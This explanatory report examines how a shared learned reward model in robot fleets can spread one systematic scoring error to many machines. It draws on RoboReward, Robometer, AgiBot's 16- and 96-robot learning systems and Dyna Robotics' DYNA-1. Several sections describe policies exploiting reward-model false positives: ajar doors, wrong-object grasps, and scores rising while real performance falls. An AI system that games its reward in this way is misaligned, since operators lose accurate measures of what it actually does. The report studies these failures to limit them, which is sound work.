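# Shared reward models in robot fleets: how one scoring error can spread to many machines, and what limits it

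## How one reward model comes to shape many robots

A robot fleet is a group of robots or vehicles that one operator runs, or that one supplier equips with the same software. Examples include driverless taxis, delivery robots and the arms that sort orders in warehouses. According to Robohub's *Interactive fleet learning* (2023), robots in a swarm coordinate on one job in a shared space, while those in a fleet run the same control program in separate places, for example at different bins on an assembly line. Developers increasingly train that program by machine learning, and some use a second program, the reward model, to score the practice attempts. If the reward model consistently makes the same mistake, the mistake can pass into the control program during training, and from there into every machine that runs it.

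### Policies, rewards and synthetic preferences

Roboticists call a robot's control program a policy. It takes in sensor data, usually with an instruction in words, and outputs the robot's next movements. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Developers build them by starting with a vision-language model (VLM), a neural network that takes images or video together with text, and training it further to output robot actions.

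In reinforcement learning the robot tries a task many times, each attempt earns a number, the reward, and training shifts the policy towards whatever earned more. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, state the aim as finding the policy π with the largest value of

V^π = E^π[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E^π is the average over the policy's attempts. The formula has no separate term for what the developer wants, such as a tidy kitchen, so r has to represent it.

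In a simulator, r is easy to compute because the computer already holds the position of every object. A real kitchen has no such record. A person can watch and mark each attempt, or an engineer can write a scoring rule by hand. Lee and colleagues call such rules brittle, and they blame the need for human labour for keeping reinforcement learning out of wide use on real robots. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), similarly describes detailed annotation by hand as costly, subjective and hard to scale. If a thousand robots each made 100 half-minute attempts a day, they would produce more than 800 hours of video daily, which would take over 100 people a full shift to watch.

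A reward model scores a robot's attempts so that a person doesn't have to watch them. It is a trained network, today usually based on a VLM, that turns a video and an instruction into a score. The RoboReward models give a whole attempt a mark from 1, when the final state shows no change relevant to the task, to 5, when it meets every requirement. Reward models can save a lot of labour. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) used one frozen model, meaning one that no longer changed, to supply the rewards and detect success at three or four robot stations that pushed blocks around a table. The reward for each step was the drop in the predicted number of steps still to go. One person looked after all the stations, mostly to put back fallen blocks or reshuffle the table, and in about 20 hours the success rate rose from roughly 62 to 87 per cent.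 One reward model can therefore already serve several physical robots, though this example was on the scale of one room.

It is often easier to tell which of two attempts went better than to give each an absolute score. When an AI model makes such judgements in a person's place, the results are called synthetic preferences, a term used here to include AI-made ratings of single attempts. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, took pairs of short recordings of robot behaviour, reduced each recording to its first, middle and last frame, and asked Google's VLM Gemini to describe and compare the two. They used a second query to turn the answer into a label for which recording was better, or for no difference. Ten thousand comparisons took about 10 hours.

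Developers commonly train a reward model on labels of this kind. Luu and colleagues instead trained the policy directly on the labels, because errors in a reward model carry over into whatever learns from it. The labelling model's own errors still reduced performance. Across four simulated tasks, the policies succeeded 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 78 per cent when the same method used labels from an oracle, a stand-in for a perfect judge.

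AI judgement can enter even earlier, in the reward model's training data. Public collections of robot videos consist mostly of successes, so Lee and colleagues created failures by keeping the videos and changing the instructions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows a failure if the instruction was to clean the pot. One model described each video, language models proposed new instructions, and a VLM removed labels that did not fit. People verified the test set, but for the training set the team relied on the automatic check and some recordings that people had scored. Zhang and colleagues warn that labels made by a model inherit its errors, and that sparse human checks can miss systematic ones.

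### One error followed through

In a hypothetical example, a robot has to close a refrigerator door. Sometimes the seal doesn't catch and the door stays open by a few millimetres. The door looks shut in the camera image, so the reward model scores the failed attempt as a success, which is a false positive.

Suppose that in 100 attempts the robot shuts the door properly 60 times, leaves it ajar 20 times and plainly fails 20 times. The reward model accepts 80 attempts, including the 20 that left the door ajar. The developer retrains the policy to imitate the accepted attempts, which is one of the simplest ways to use scores. If the imitation is perfect, the new policy shuts the door 75 times in 100 and leaves it ajar 25 times. The success rate measured by the reward model rises from 80 to 100 per cent. The true rate also rises, from 60 to 75 per cent, so the update looks like an improvement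 by either measure. The developer releases it, and every robot in the fleet now leaves one door in four ajar, compared with one in five under the old policy.

The robots then send back new videos. The same reward model scores them and accepts them all, so the next round of training has nothing to correct. A method that optimises the score more aggressively could make things worse. If a hard push sometimes makes the door bounce open, a gentle push may score higher on average while leaving the door ajar more often. Reinforcement learning will then favour the gentle push until the robot hardly ever shuts the door. This is called over-optimisation, where the score rises while performance on the real task gets worse.

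More data would correct random errors, but not systematic ones. If the reward model had accepted ajar doors at random half the time, the share of ajar doors in the example would have fallen to 14 per cent after one round of retraining and to 8 per cent after two. A systematic error recurs whenever the same conditions recur, so a thousand robots collect a thousand times as many examples of it as one robot would.

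The refrigerator example is made up, but researchers have observed its steps separately. Ghasemipour and colleagues simulated a robot pushing a peg into a socket. The cameras could not show whether the peg had reached the end, so the researchers added a bonus for attempts in which it had. In a home, such a bonus would require another sensor. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy that learned only from a VLM's verdicts. Its predicted reward rose during training, but it never solved the task. In *Robometer*, which introduces a reward model of that name, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) report that RoboReward frequently gave its top score to a robot that had picked up the wrong object, which reinforced the behaviour. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that wrong-object failures increased under both reward models, and they also observed the effect on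 a physical arm with Robometer. Extending this result from one arm to a fleet is an inference, but a small one where all the robots run the same policy.

### What a fleet can share

The robots in a fleet can share a reward model, training data, a policy and an update channel. Robots that share one of these often share the others, but each spreads different things through the fleet.

A shared reward model spreads a standard of success, and any error in it, to robots through training, so the model need not be on the robots themselves. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) sent only the policy to their 16 robots and kept the networks that estimated the value of actions on a central computer. Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction more generally in *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, assigning reward code and verifiers to the process that improves a robot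 rather than to the robot's execution of a task. An engineer examining a robot that had learned to close refrigerators incorrectly would find the fault in the policy on board, but would have to look elsewhere for the scores that produced it.

Policies trained on the same data share its gaps and bad examples. If no recording shows a refrigerator with a worn seal, no policy trained on the collection has practised with one, whichever reward model is used. A reward model's errors can also enter the data when developers use the model to choose recordings. Liang and colleagues, for instance, used Robometer to select useful segments from unsorted recordings and then trained policies on them. A bad recording selected because of a false positive can stay in the dataset after the developer has replaced the reward model.

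Robots that share a policy share its faults, whatever caused them. A shared policy does not require a reward model. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes up to 96 robots that pool their experience in one policy while human operators mark each attempt as a success or a failure. The update channel carries whatever the fleet operator sends, such as a policy, a map or a configuration file, and determines how fast a fault spreads. Through it, a flawed policy that would otherwise stay in the laboratory can reach every robot overnight, and so can the repair.

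A robot's control software and the model that evaluates it may also be built on the same foundation model. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes this arrangement for the company's driving software and its Critic, which evaluates the software and identifies where it should improve. The Critic is not necessarily a reward model in the sense used here, because evaluation covers more than supplying training rewards. Still, a blind spot in the shared foundation model could in principle affect both the driving and its evaluation.

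A reward model can link otherwise unrelated fleets. RoboReward and Robometer are both publicly available, so several companies could train their robots with the same one. Their policies would differ, since the robots have different bodies and have practised on different data. One robot might push a refrigerator door with a closed gripper and another swing it by the handle, yet both could learn to stop as soon as the door looks shut. The companies would release updates on different days, so similar failures would tend to appear at different times. Even companies that chose different reward models might see similar errors, because RoboReward and Robometer both start from the Qwen3-VL family of VLMs and learn partly from the same public robot recordings. Open release makes this possible, but the published tests of the two models took place in laboratories, not in competing commercial fleets.

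### The same average with a different risk

Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if each machine failed independently. The effect on a fleet is easy to calculate. Let each of N robots fail on a given day with probability p, and write 1 for a robot that fails and 0 for one that does not. The expected number of failures is then the sum of N averages, each equal to p:

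mean = Np

This holds whether or not the failures have anything to do with each other. The spread around the mean does depend on it. Each robot contributes a variance of p(1 − p). If r is the correlation between any two robots, every ordered pair adds a covariance of rp(1 − p), and there are N(N − 1) such pairs. Adding up gives

variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

The robots fail independently at r = 0, while at r = 1 either all of them fail or none does. The following figures are for a fleet of 1,000 robots with p = 0.001, where the standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

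| Correlation r | Mean failures per day | Standard deviation | A pattern of failures that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | about 1 | None on 37 per cent of days; more than five on about one day in 1,700 |
| 0.1 | 1 | about 10 | About 100 robots on one day in 100; none on the other days |
| 1 | 1 | about 32 | All 1,000 robots on one day in 1,000; none on the other days |

An operator who reports one failure per thousand robot-days is correct in every row. Testing a single robot for longer does not distinguish the rows, because it measures only p. Watching the whole fleet improves the estimate of p less than the number of robots suggests. At r = 0.1, a day's data from 1,000 robots gives about as precise an estimate as a day's data from 10 independent ones. At r = 1, the fleet has a 69 per cent chance of going a year without any failure, assuming each day's outcome is independent of the last.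 With independent robots, the operator would see about 365 failures to investigate in the same year.

The difference matters most where people stand by to help. Robohub describes fleets with at least ten robots per remote supervisor, so 1,000 robots would have at most 100 supervisors. They can handle one failure or five, but if all 1,000 robots need help at the same moment, at least 900 have to wait.

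The values 0.1 and 1 are illustrations, and a shared reward model does not fix r by itself. Once a release has made every robot leave one door in four ajar, the individual slips may be independent, but p is now far too high everywhere. The correlation comes from the release, because nobody knows beforehand whether the update contains the flaw, and either all the robots will receive it or none will. A common trigger, such as a cold spell that stiffens door seals across a city one morning, has a similar effect.

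### Whether it has happened

As of early December 2026, no publicly documented fleet failure appears to have been traced to a shared reward model. The nearest cases involve other shared software. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026), Waymo recalled almost 4,000 driverless taxis in June 2026 after several had driven into closed construction zones on freeways, and the US road safety regulator said every recalled vehicle had the fault. The recall is good evidence that one flaw can be present throughout a large fleet, but not evidence about reward models, because a car may fail to recognise a closed ramp for many reasons, including its sensors, maps and training data.

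The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because general-purpose reward models for robots are new. RoboReward and Robometer both date from 2026. An investigator would also need the training records and scores, not just the robot, to trace a failure to a reward model.

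## Robot fleets that train one shared policy: 16 robots and 96 robots

A reward model's mistake can reach a whole fleet during training only if the fleet turns many robots' attempts into one policy. The robot maker AgiBot and its research partners described two such systems in 2026, one with 16 robots and one with 96. In both, physical robots sent data from their attempts to central computers, which kept revising a single policy while the robots worked. The larger system used people rather than a reward model to judge the attempts, but it shows where a reward model would fit.

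### Sixteen robots and one learner

Wang and colleagues' system, Learning While Deploying, ran on 16 two-armed robots with three cameras each. Twelve worked on four long tasks, with three robots each on brewing tea, making fruit juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes into a box. Each attempt at these typically took three to five minutes. The other four restocked groceries in four settings, such as a freezer with a door, and each setting counted as a task, making eight tasks in total.

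Much of the training took place before the fleet started. The team had about 650 hours of recordings, including 337 hours of human demonstrations, 128 hours of attempts by earlier policies and 188 hours in which people deliberately explored ways to fail. They first trained the policy to copy the demonstrations, then improved it by reinforcement learning on all the recordings, without running any robots.

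In the next stage, each robot attempted its task with the current policy, and a person could take over when an attempt was going wrong. Successful attempts received a reward of 1, and all others received 0. The robot uploaded the complete recording of each attempt to a pool of recordings from all eight tasks. A central learner trained on a roughly equal mix of this pool and the older recordings, and every 50 training steps it sent the new policy to all 16 robots. A four-hour run produced about 60 robot-hours of new experience.

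A single number at the end of a four-minute attempt gives little information about which movements mattered. The learner therefore trained a second network, a critic, to estimate the value of each one-second piece of movement. In simplified notation, the critic's target for a piece was

target = r + γ^H · V_τ(s′)

Here r is the reward earned during the piece, s′ is the situation at the end of it, H is the number of time steps in the piece (30) and γ is 0.9999. V_τ(s′) is a quantile of the critic's scores for the actions that robots had taken in situations like s′. During fleet training the team set this quantile high, in effect assuming that the policy will choose one of the better recorded actions. Value then spreads backwards from the end of a successful attempt to its earliest steps, such as the first scoop of tea leaves. Training moved the policy towards actions with higher values.

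The critic is learned, but its standard of success comes from the labels. If a failed cup of tea were labeled a success, the critic would assign more value to the movements that led to it, just as it would for a real success.

Wang and colleagues report that the final policy averaged 0.95 over the eight tasks, compared with 0.76 for the policy that only copied demonstrations. Reinforcement learning on the stored recordings accounts for 0.12 of the gain, and the fleet's four hours for the other 0.07. The average mixes two measures. For groceries, the score is the share of attempts that succeeded, while for the long tasks, trained evaluators gave each step 1, 0.5 or 0 and averaged the steps. A robot that completed six steps out of seven and failed the last would score 0.86 without finishing the task. On the long tasks alone, the final policy averaged 0.91.

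The team also compared its method with RECAP, which uses rewards differently. RECAP trains a network to predict how an attempt will turn out, marks each piece of movement as "better" or "worse" than expected, and trains the policy with that mark as an extra input. It always marks human corrections as "better", whatever the network predicts. At run time, the policy always gets the "better" mark. RECAP averaged 0.85 on the same eight tasks.

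### Who labelled the attempts

Wang and colleagues say who graded the long tasks in the final tests, but not who or what assigned the success labels during fleet training. Operators were there to take over failing attempts, so they may well have entered the labels too, though a program could have done it for some tasks. The labels for the older recordings are easier to trace. Demonstrations were selected because they succeeded, and the team treated all recordings of deliberate exploration as failures.

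*SOP* (2026), an earlier paper on the AgiBot platform, describes the system for sharing experience and updates that Learning While Deploying builds on. It says the system relied on human interventions or on rewards written for a specific task, and it names learned reward models as future work. This makes it more likely that humans provided the labels in Learning While Deploying, but it doesn't settle the question. Learning While Deploying is therefore good evidence that many robots can learn from one set of labels, but it isn't evidence of how reliable automatic labels are.

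### How fast an update arrives

In an eight-hour run with 16 robots, new policies were typically ready for use on a robot 38 seconds after the learner published them, and 99 per cent were ready within 55 seconds. A finished attempt typically became available for training after 41 seconds. *SOP* reports a similar range for policy updates, from seconds to tens of seconds. Robots switch policies between attempts, so a robot halfway through making a cocktail finishes it with the old version.

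One mislabelled attempt has little influence on a policy that learns from hundreds of others. But if the same error recurs at several stations, it can start to affect the shared policy within minutes, and every robot will receive the changed policy less than a minute later. The published procedure sends each new version to all the robots without first testing it on a few. A staged rollout would add that test, but would slow learning.

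Very frequent updates are not always better for learning. In tests with 16 robots, *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports a success rate of 75 per cent with an update every 100 training steps, 86.7 per cent with one every 500 and 80 per cent with one every 1,500. Pausing to check updates would not necessarily reduce performance much, although these tests did not include such a pause.

### Ninety-six robots and a pass mark

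*Learning from Fleet Experience* appeared in October 2026 and calls its method Collective Experience Learning. In the hardest of its five tasks, the robot had to pack a manual, a cable, a charger, a case and a phone into a box and close the lid, which took two to three minutes. As with the 16-robot system, people provided the initial skill by giving demonstrations and then taking over from struggling robots to show the right movements.

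After that, the policy learned movements only from the robots' own attempts. An operator marked each attempt as a pass or a fail and reset the table. Passes went into a shared collection of recordings, which the policy learned to imitate. Fails were used only to identify where the policy needed practice. For each fail, the software took up to three seconds of the recording from shortly before the end and searched the passes for moments with similar camera images and arm positions. It then made the ten best matches more likely to appear in training. If a robot had dropped the lid, for example, the policy would train more on recordings of another robot putting a lid on properly.

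With 96 robots, success at phone packaging rose from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent. The team measured each rate over 120 attempts on two robots that had taken no part in the training. With only 120 attempts, 118 of them successful, the true value of the higher rate could plausibly be anywhere from 94 to over 99 per cent. Six people who operated the robots remotely averaged 75 per cent.

RECAP reached 75 per cent on the same task, slightly below the policy it started from. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the team ran only one round of RECAP, and the original method uses several.

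### Why pool experience at all

The simplest reason to share a policy, despite the shared faults, is that robots can learn from events they have never encountered. The 96 robots made 9,834 attempts in one working day, or about 102 each. Suppose a charger gets stuck in its rack once in 1,000 attempts. A robot working alone would have a 10 per cent chance of encountering this in a day, while the fleet would encounter it about ten times. If some of those attempts succeed, every robot can learn how to recover.

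Wang and colleagues make a similar case with a kitchen robot that was trained in a laboratory and then placed in a home with a higher counter and a transparent cocktail shaker. No developer can record every kitchen in advance, but a large fleet will work in many of them. Measurements in *SOP* support the value of practice on the robots themselves. Adding 80 hours of human demonstrations raised one policy's success rate from 58 to 61 per cent, while three hours of robot practice raised it from 57 to 80 per cent. Fleets also learned faster, with four robots together reaching 80 per cent on grocery tasks in 72 minutes, compared with 174 minutes for one robot.

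Training on data from a single robot can make a policy worse. In the 96-robot project, the policy for assembling a stool succeeded in 63 per cent of attempts after the initial demonstrations. After further training on human corrections from one robot, success on the two test robots fell to under 2 per cent. With corrections from four robots, it rose to 80 per cent. The researchers suspect that the policy trained on one robot's corrections had adapted too closely to that robot's surroundings and one operator's habits.

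The later stage, without corrections, also needed many robots. Phone packaging started at 79 per cent and fell to 51 per cent with four robots and 71 per cent with eight, but rose to 87 per cent with 16. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so these results do not separate the benefit of more robots from the benefit of more data.

Pooling data works here because the robots differ. One robot has a slightly crooked camera and another has a loose gripper, so the shared policy can't rely on either quirk. Pooling doesn't protect against the errors of a single reward model used by all 96 robots. The policy could learn those errors just as it could learn one operator's habits.

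### A fleet can absorb faults that stay local

The same 96-robot run provides unusually good figures on how breakdowns affect a fleet. Over almost seven hours of operation, 22 robots had a total of 30 faults, including lost network connections, flat batteries and a broken link to a sensor. *Learning from Fleet Experience* counts faults that began within two minutes of each other as one event, and reports an event every 22 minutes on average. Yet the fleet lost only 8.3 of its 660 robot-hours to faults, or 1.3 per cent. In the ten minutes after a typical event, the fleet finished 99 per cent as many attempts as in the ten minutes before.

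The fleet lost little time mainly because its design restarts only the affected robot while the others carry on. In a model by the same team, stopping the whole system for ten minutes after each event would have left the fleet an estimated 68.5 per cent of its time for collecting attempts. A fleet of 1,024 robots would have had 17 per cent, because a larger fleet has more faults and each one stops more robots. With local restarts, the expected loss stays at 1.3 per cent for any fleet size, as long as each robot breaks down as often as before.

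These calculations leave out failures of the equipment that all the robots shared. Computers in the cloud sent the robots their movements over a single network link, about one second's worth at a time. If that link had failed for just over five minutes, the 96 robots together would have lost as much time as they did in all 30 faults. A smaller failure of this kind did occur within the fleet when a host computer ran out of memory and four neighbouring robots stopped within two minutes of each other.

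Unlike a broken link, a shared labelling error does not stop anything from running. The recovery software checks for programs that no longer respond and for data that belong to the wrong robot. It does not catch a failed attempt marked as a success, because the recording is complete and comes from the right robot, so the attempt goes into training. The fleet could therefore show 98.7 per cent availability all day while its policy learned to leave lids open.

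Human labels can be wrong too, and people who follow the same written criteria will all miss whatever those criteria omit. But they still differ in borderline cases: one operator may pass a slightly raised lid that another would fail, and someone who sees a box spring open may judge the next one differently. A reward model would apply the same judgement at all 96 stations until somebody corrected it.

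Developers still have a strong incentive to replace people. Outside the lunch break, the fleet finished 24 attempts a minute, and each needed a label before the policy could learn from it. Other developers are trying to let each person supervise more robots. *HELP* (2026) describes a system in which two operators supervise 12 robots, one stepping in remotely and the other watching the floor. At that ratio, 96 robots would still need 16 people.

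### What changes with a reward model

Suppose a reward model takes over the pass marks in a fleet that learns only from passes. Let s be the true success rate and f the false-positive rate, meaning the fraction of failures that the reward model accepts. To keep the calculation simple, assume that it never rejects a success. Then a fraction s of all attempts enters the collection correctly and a fraction f(1 − s) enters it wrongly. The wrong share of the collection is

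w = f(1 − s) / [f(1 − s) + s]

If f = 0.10 and s = 0.79, close to the starting point for phone packaging, 10,000 attempts produce 7,900 successes and 210 accepted failures, so w is about 2.6 per cent. At s = 0.5, w is about 9 per cent. The same reward model causes a much larger error when the policy rarely succeeds. After training on demonstrations alone, the phone-packaging policy succeeded in only two of 120 attempts. At that rate, more than 85 per cent of the attempts accepted as successes would be failures. Human corrections at the start would therefore reduce the share of failures accepted in the later, automatic stage.

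The policy's behavior depends on which failures the reward model accepts, as well as on the wrong share. The table compares two reward models that both start at f = 0.10. One has a one-in-ten chance of accepting any failure. The other accepts every failure of one type, such as a raised lid, which makes up a tenth of all failures, and rejects all other failures. In each round, the policy imitates the accepted attempts perfectly.

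| True success rate at the start | Failure rate after one round, either model | After two rounds, random errors | After two rounds, raised lid always accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 2.6% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 1.7% | 85.5% | 37.1% | 85.5% |

Random errors fade from round to round while the consistent one stays, as with the refrigerator door. After the first round, raised lids are the only failures left, so f has risen from 0.10 to 1. A developer who measured the reward model before training would have a figure that was correct at the time but no longer applies.

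A result in *Learning from Fleet Experience* leads to the same conclusion for small training steps. Under simplifying assumptions, it proves that imitating passes moves a policy in the direction that makes a pass more likely. The proof depends on the label, so with false positives the policy moves towards a higher chance of being accepted, P = s + f(1 − s). Writing ∇ for the direction of steepest increase gives

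∇P = (1 − f)∇s + (1 − s)∇f

If errors are random, f does not depend on what the policy does, so the last term is zero. The policy still moves towards real success, but the training signal is weaker. If the reward model favours one behaviour, the last term moves the policy towards failures that it accepts. The last term can outweigh the first when real success is hard to improve and the accepted failure is easy to produce.

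The search for useful examples could increase the effect of a false pass mark. When a robot visibly fails to close a lid, the software looks for passes that resemble the moments before the failure. A raised lid wrongly marked as a pass may resemble those moments more closely than a properly closed one, so it could get extra weight in training. No experiment has tested this. Without the search, success with 16 robots dropped from 86.7 to 64.2 per cent.

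A consistent scoring error would affect Learning While Deploying differently, because its critic learns from failures as well as successes, but the error would still give the wrong action a high value. The method also slightly favours speed, because its discount factor, γ, is below 1. If leaving the lid up saved five seconds and still counted as a success, its value would be about 1.5 per cent higher than that of closing the lid.

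### Learned scoring in commercial robots

Learned scoring is central to a commercial product from the California company Dyna Robotics. Its DYNA-1 policy controls a pair of fixed arms that fold napkins and laundry. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Dyna trained the policy by reinforcement learning with a custom reward model, and the company puts its success rate at more than 99.4 per cent without human help. According to the company's announcement on RoboticsTomorrow, the robot worked at 60 per cent of human speed and could run for more than 24 hours.

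The fullest description of the reward model, in Robotics and Automation News (2025), also comes from Dyna. The company says the model's feedback lets the robot try new behaviour, recover from mistakes and produce high-quality training data while working alone. It also says that repeated training with the reward model enabled DYNA-1, which had needed frequent human help, to work independently for eight hours and later for more than 24.

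These robots now run for up to 16 hours a day in hotels and laundries, according to heise online, and Dyna's 2026 announcement of a successor, DYNA-2, in the Winchester Sun also mentions restaurants. The company's chief executive, Lindon Gao, told The Robot Report that its models "continuously improve with each customer deployment". His remark does not establish that the reward model chooses which customer recordings go into training, but if it does, a mistake made in one hotel's laundry room could affect robots in another hotel.

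Among 2026 deployments, DYNA-1 remains the clearest commercial case. AgiBot has also piloted reinforcement learning on an active production line at the electronics manufacturer Longcheer (The Robot Report, *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system*, 2025). But a factory robot can often learn without a learned reward model, for instance when a sensor confirms that a part is in place.

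Dyna's success rate does not show how often its reward model accepts a bad fold. Dyna says the robot sometimes pulls two napkins from the stack instead of one. Hypothetically, the reward model could mistake two napkins folded together for one, since they might look the same from above. It would then teach the robot to keep folding two at once, and if Dyna also used the model to count successes, the error would raise the published success rate. A person counting the napkins would catch the error.

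## How accurate robot reward models are: RoboReward, Robometer and later tests

RoboReward and Robometer are both public, so anyone can compare their scores with human judgement. In published tests, they score robot attempts more accurately than most general-purpose VLMs, but they still rate some failed attempts as successes, and many of their errors are systematic.

### How RoboReward learned to give marks

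Lee and colleagues released RoboReward in January 2026 in two sizes, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). It scores each whole attempt once, at the end, on a scale from 1 to 5. A 1 means no relevant change, and a 2 means a small but insufficient change. A 3 means good progress that misses a major requirement or several smaller ones. A 4 means that only one minor requirement is missing, and a 5 means complete success.

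The team chose this scale after an experiment in simulation. They trained some reward models to output only success or failure, and others to estimate progress on either a continuous or a five-level scale. Policies learned nearly as quickly from the progress estimates as from the simulator's own rewards, but much more slowly from the models' success-or-failure outputs. Five levels worked about as well as a continuous scale, and people can apply them more consistently.

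Most of the training videos came from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million robot demonstrations from many laboratories. Lee and colleagues treated every demonstration they took from it as a success. They added recordings, including real failures, from RoboArena, a project in which people run competing policies on real robots and score the results.

The team created more failure examples by changing the instructions attached to successful videos, as described earlier, and by cutting videos short. For example, a video of a robot putting a mug in a sink may end with the mug still in the gripper if it is cut off halfway. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini planned the new instructions and checked the resulting labels. The final training set had 45,072 examples.

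In both kinds of artificial failure, the robot moves competently but either performs a different task or stops partway through the right one. Neither kind includes the sort of failures a robot produces while it is learning, such as a gripper slipping off a handle or a lid springing open.

### RoboRewardBench

Lee and colleagues also built a test, RoboRewardBench, from 2,831 episodes with 14 types of robot, and ran 22 models on it. If rᵢ is the correct mark for episode i and r̂ᵢ is the model's mark, the mean absolute error over N episodes is

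MAE = (1/N) Σ |r̂ᵢ − rᵢ|

A perfect model would score 0. If all five marks were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would score 1.2. The table gives some of the results, including those for Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen models.

| Model | Error over all 23 subsets | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
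| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

The overall figure gives each subset equal weight, so RoboArena's 1,000 episodes count the same as 19 episodes from a wheelchair-mounted arm. But RoboArena probably better indicates how a reward model would perform in training, because people scored real attempts. In the other subsets, the failures are artificial, and GPT-5 mini helped create and check the labels. A person then reviewed each test example while seeing GPT-5 mini's reasoning. This may have helped GPT-5 mini finish second overall. On RoboArena, it did slightly worse than Qwen3-VL 8B, the model Lee and colleagues used to build RoboReward 8B.

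The artificial failures also had an uneven effect. Without them, the overall error of RoboReward 4B rose from 0.845 to 1.450, but its error on RoboArena hardly changed, going from 0.806 to 0.797. They clearly taught the model to recognise more artificial failures, but there is no sign in the RoboArena result that they helped with real ones, although that result covers only one type of robot.

An average error also doesn't show how large the individual errors are. A figure of 0.665 could mean that two-thirds of the marks are off by one, or that one in six is off by four, the maximum. The figure doesn't separate marks that are too high from those that are too low. A developer therefore can't use it as the false-positive rate f in the earlier calculation for phone packaging.

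Performance also varied widely between settings. RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place recordings and 1.39 on a set in which two arms handled a towel. The extra training lowered the model's average error but raised its error on recordings of table setting and coffee making, from 0.70 for the unmodified Qwen3-VL 8B to 1.20.

The ranking dates from January 2026, and the newest general-purpose models in it, such as GPT-5.2, came out in December 2025. Liang and colleagues later trained a version of Robometer on RoboReward's data alone. Its error was 0.75, which beat RoboReward 4B, a model of the same size, but not RoboReward 8B or GPT-5 mini. Scores for general-purpose models released later in 2026 do not appear to be public, so RoboReward 8B may no longer be the most accurate. But newer models are not always more accurate. GPT-5.2 had a larger error than GPT-5, which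 came out four months earlier.

### The drawer that stayed shut

Lee and colleagues tested in simulation whether a smaller error in the reward model leads to a better policy. They trained policies on three tasks with each of several versions of one reward model, saved at different stages of its training, and with the untrained base model. The correlation between the reward model's accuracy and the policy's success was 0.83. This is good evidence that improving a given reward model helps, but weaker evidence for choosing between two different models, because they may make different mistakes even with the same average error.

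The team then compared rewards from a person, RoboReward 8B and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics, by using each to train a physical robot arm to move a toy monkey onto a towel and to open a drawer. The original policy succeeded in 5 per cent of attempts with the monkey and 10 per cent with the drawer. Human rewards raised these rates to 75 and 90 per cent, RoboReward's to 50 and 80 per cent, and Gemini's to 10 and 45 per cent. Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, so the gap between human rewards and RoboReward on the drawer task is just two attempts and may be chance. The gap between RoboReward and Gemini on the monkey task is much less likely to be chance.

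In one attempt to open a drawer, the gripper missed the handle and fell to one side. The drawer stayed shut, but Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave the attempt 5 out of 5. When Lee and colleagues asked the model to describe the video, it correctly listed the objects on the table, but then described the fingers closing around the handle and the arm pulling the box. The researchers suspect that the model filled in what usually happens in such a video. In another attempt, the robot opened the drawer, but the model gave it 2 out of 5.

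The model also gave 5 out of 5 when the monkey was still hanging above the towel. In both false positives, the robot had approached correctly and missed only the last step.

### Robometer and comparisons between attempts

Robometer followed in March 2026, and Liang and colleagues presented it at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July. It scores every frame of a video, so a robot can receive rewards during an attempt. It also estimates whether the task is complete and, given two videos, which attempt was better.

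Training minimises the sum of three errors:

L = L_progress + L_success + L_preference

For a demonstration of T frames, the progress target at frame t is t/T. The task therefore counts as half done at the halfway frame, even if the robot has only moved its arm into position. Failed attempts have no such simple rule, because a robot may pick up a cup, drop it and start again. Comparisons avoid this problem because the developers need to know only that a successful attempt was better than a failed one. L_preference is small when the model gives the better attempt a high probability of being better.

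Liang and colleagues created these comparisons in three ways. Some pairs show a better and a worse attempt at the same task. Others show two different tasks with the instruction for only one of them, which teaches the model to take the instruction into account. In a third group, part of a successful video runs backwards, so a robot appears to take a cup back out of the sink.

The training data contained 1,059,370 recordings from 21 types of robot and from people. Only about 13 per cent of them came from collections that include both good and bad attempts, and nearly three-quarters of that 13 per cent came from simulators. Even the largest of these datasets therefore has few recordings of real robots failing.

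Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on new recordings they made at three universities, checking how well it ranked attempts at the same task. They used Kendall's τ, an average over pairs of attempts in which each pair counts as +1 if the order is right, −1 if it is wrong and 0 if the scores are tied. Robometer scored 0.64, RoboReward 4B 0.50 and RoboReward 8B 0.47. RoboReward gives only five possible scores, so ties may account for part of the difference. Robometer trained on RoboReward's data scored 0.55, which suggests that the new method helped and the larger dataset helped more. When Robometer was trained on progress alone, its score fell to 0.31.

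In these results, the two RoboReward models rank in the opposite order from Lee and colleagues' benchmark. The best reward model therefore depends on the test, and a developer would need a test that resembles the robot's actual work.

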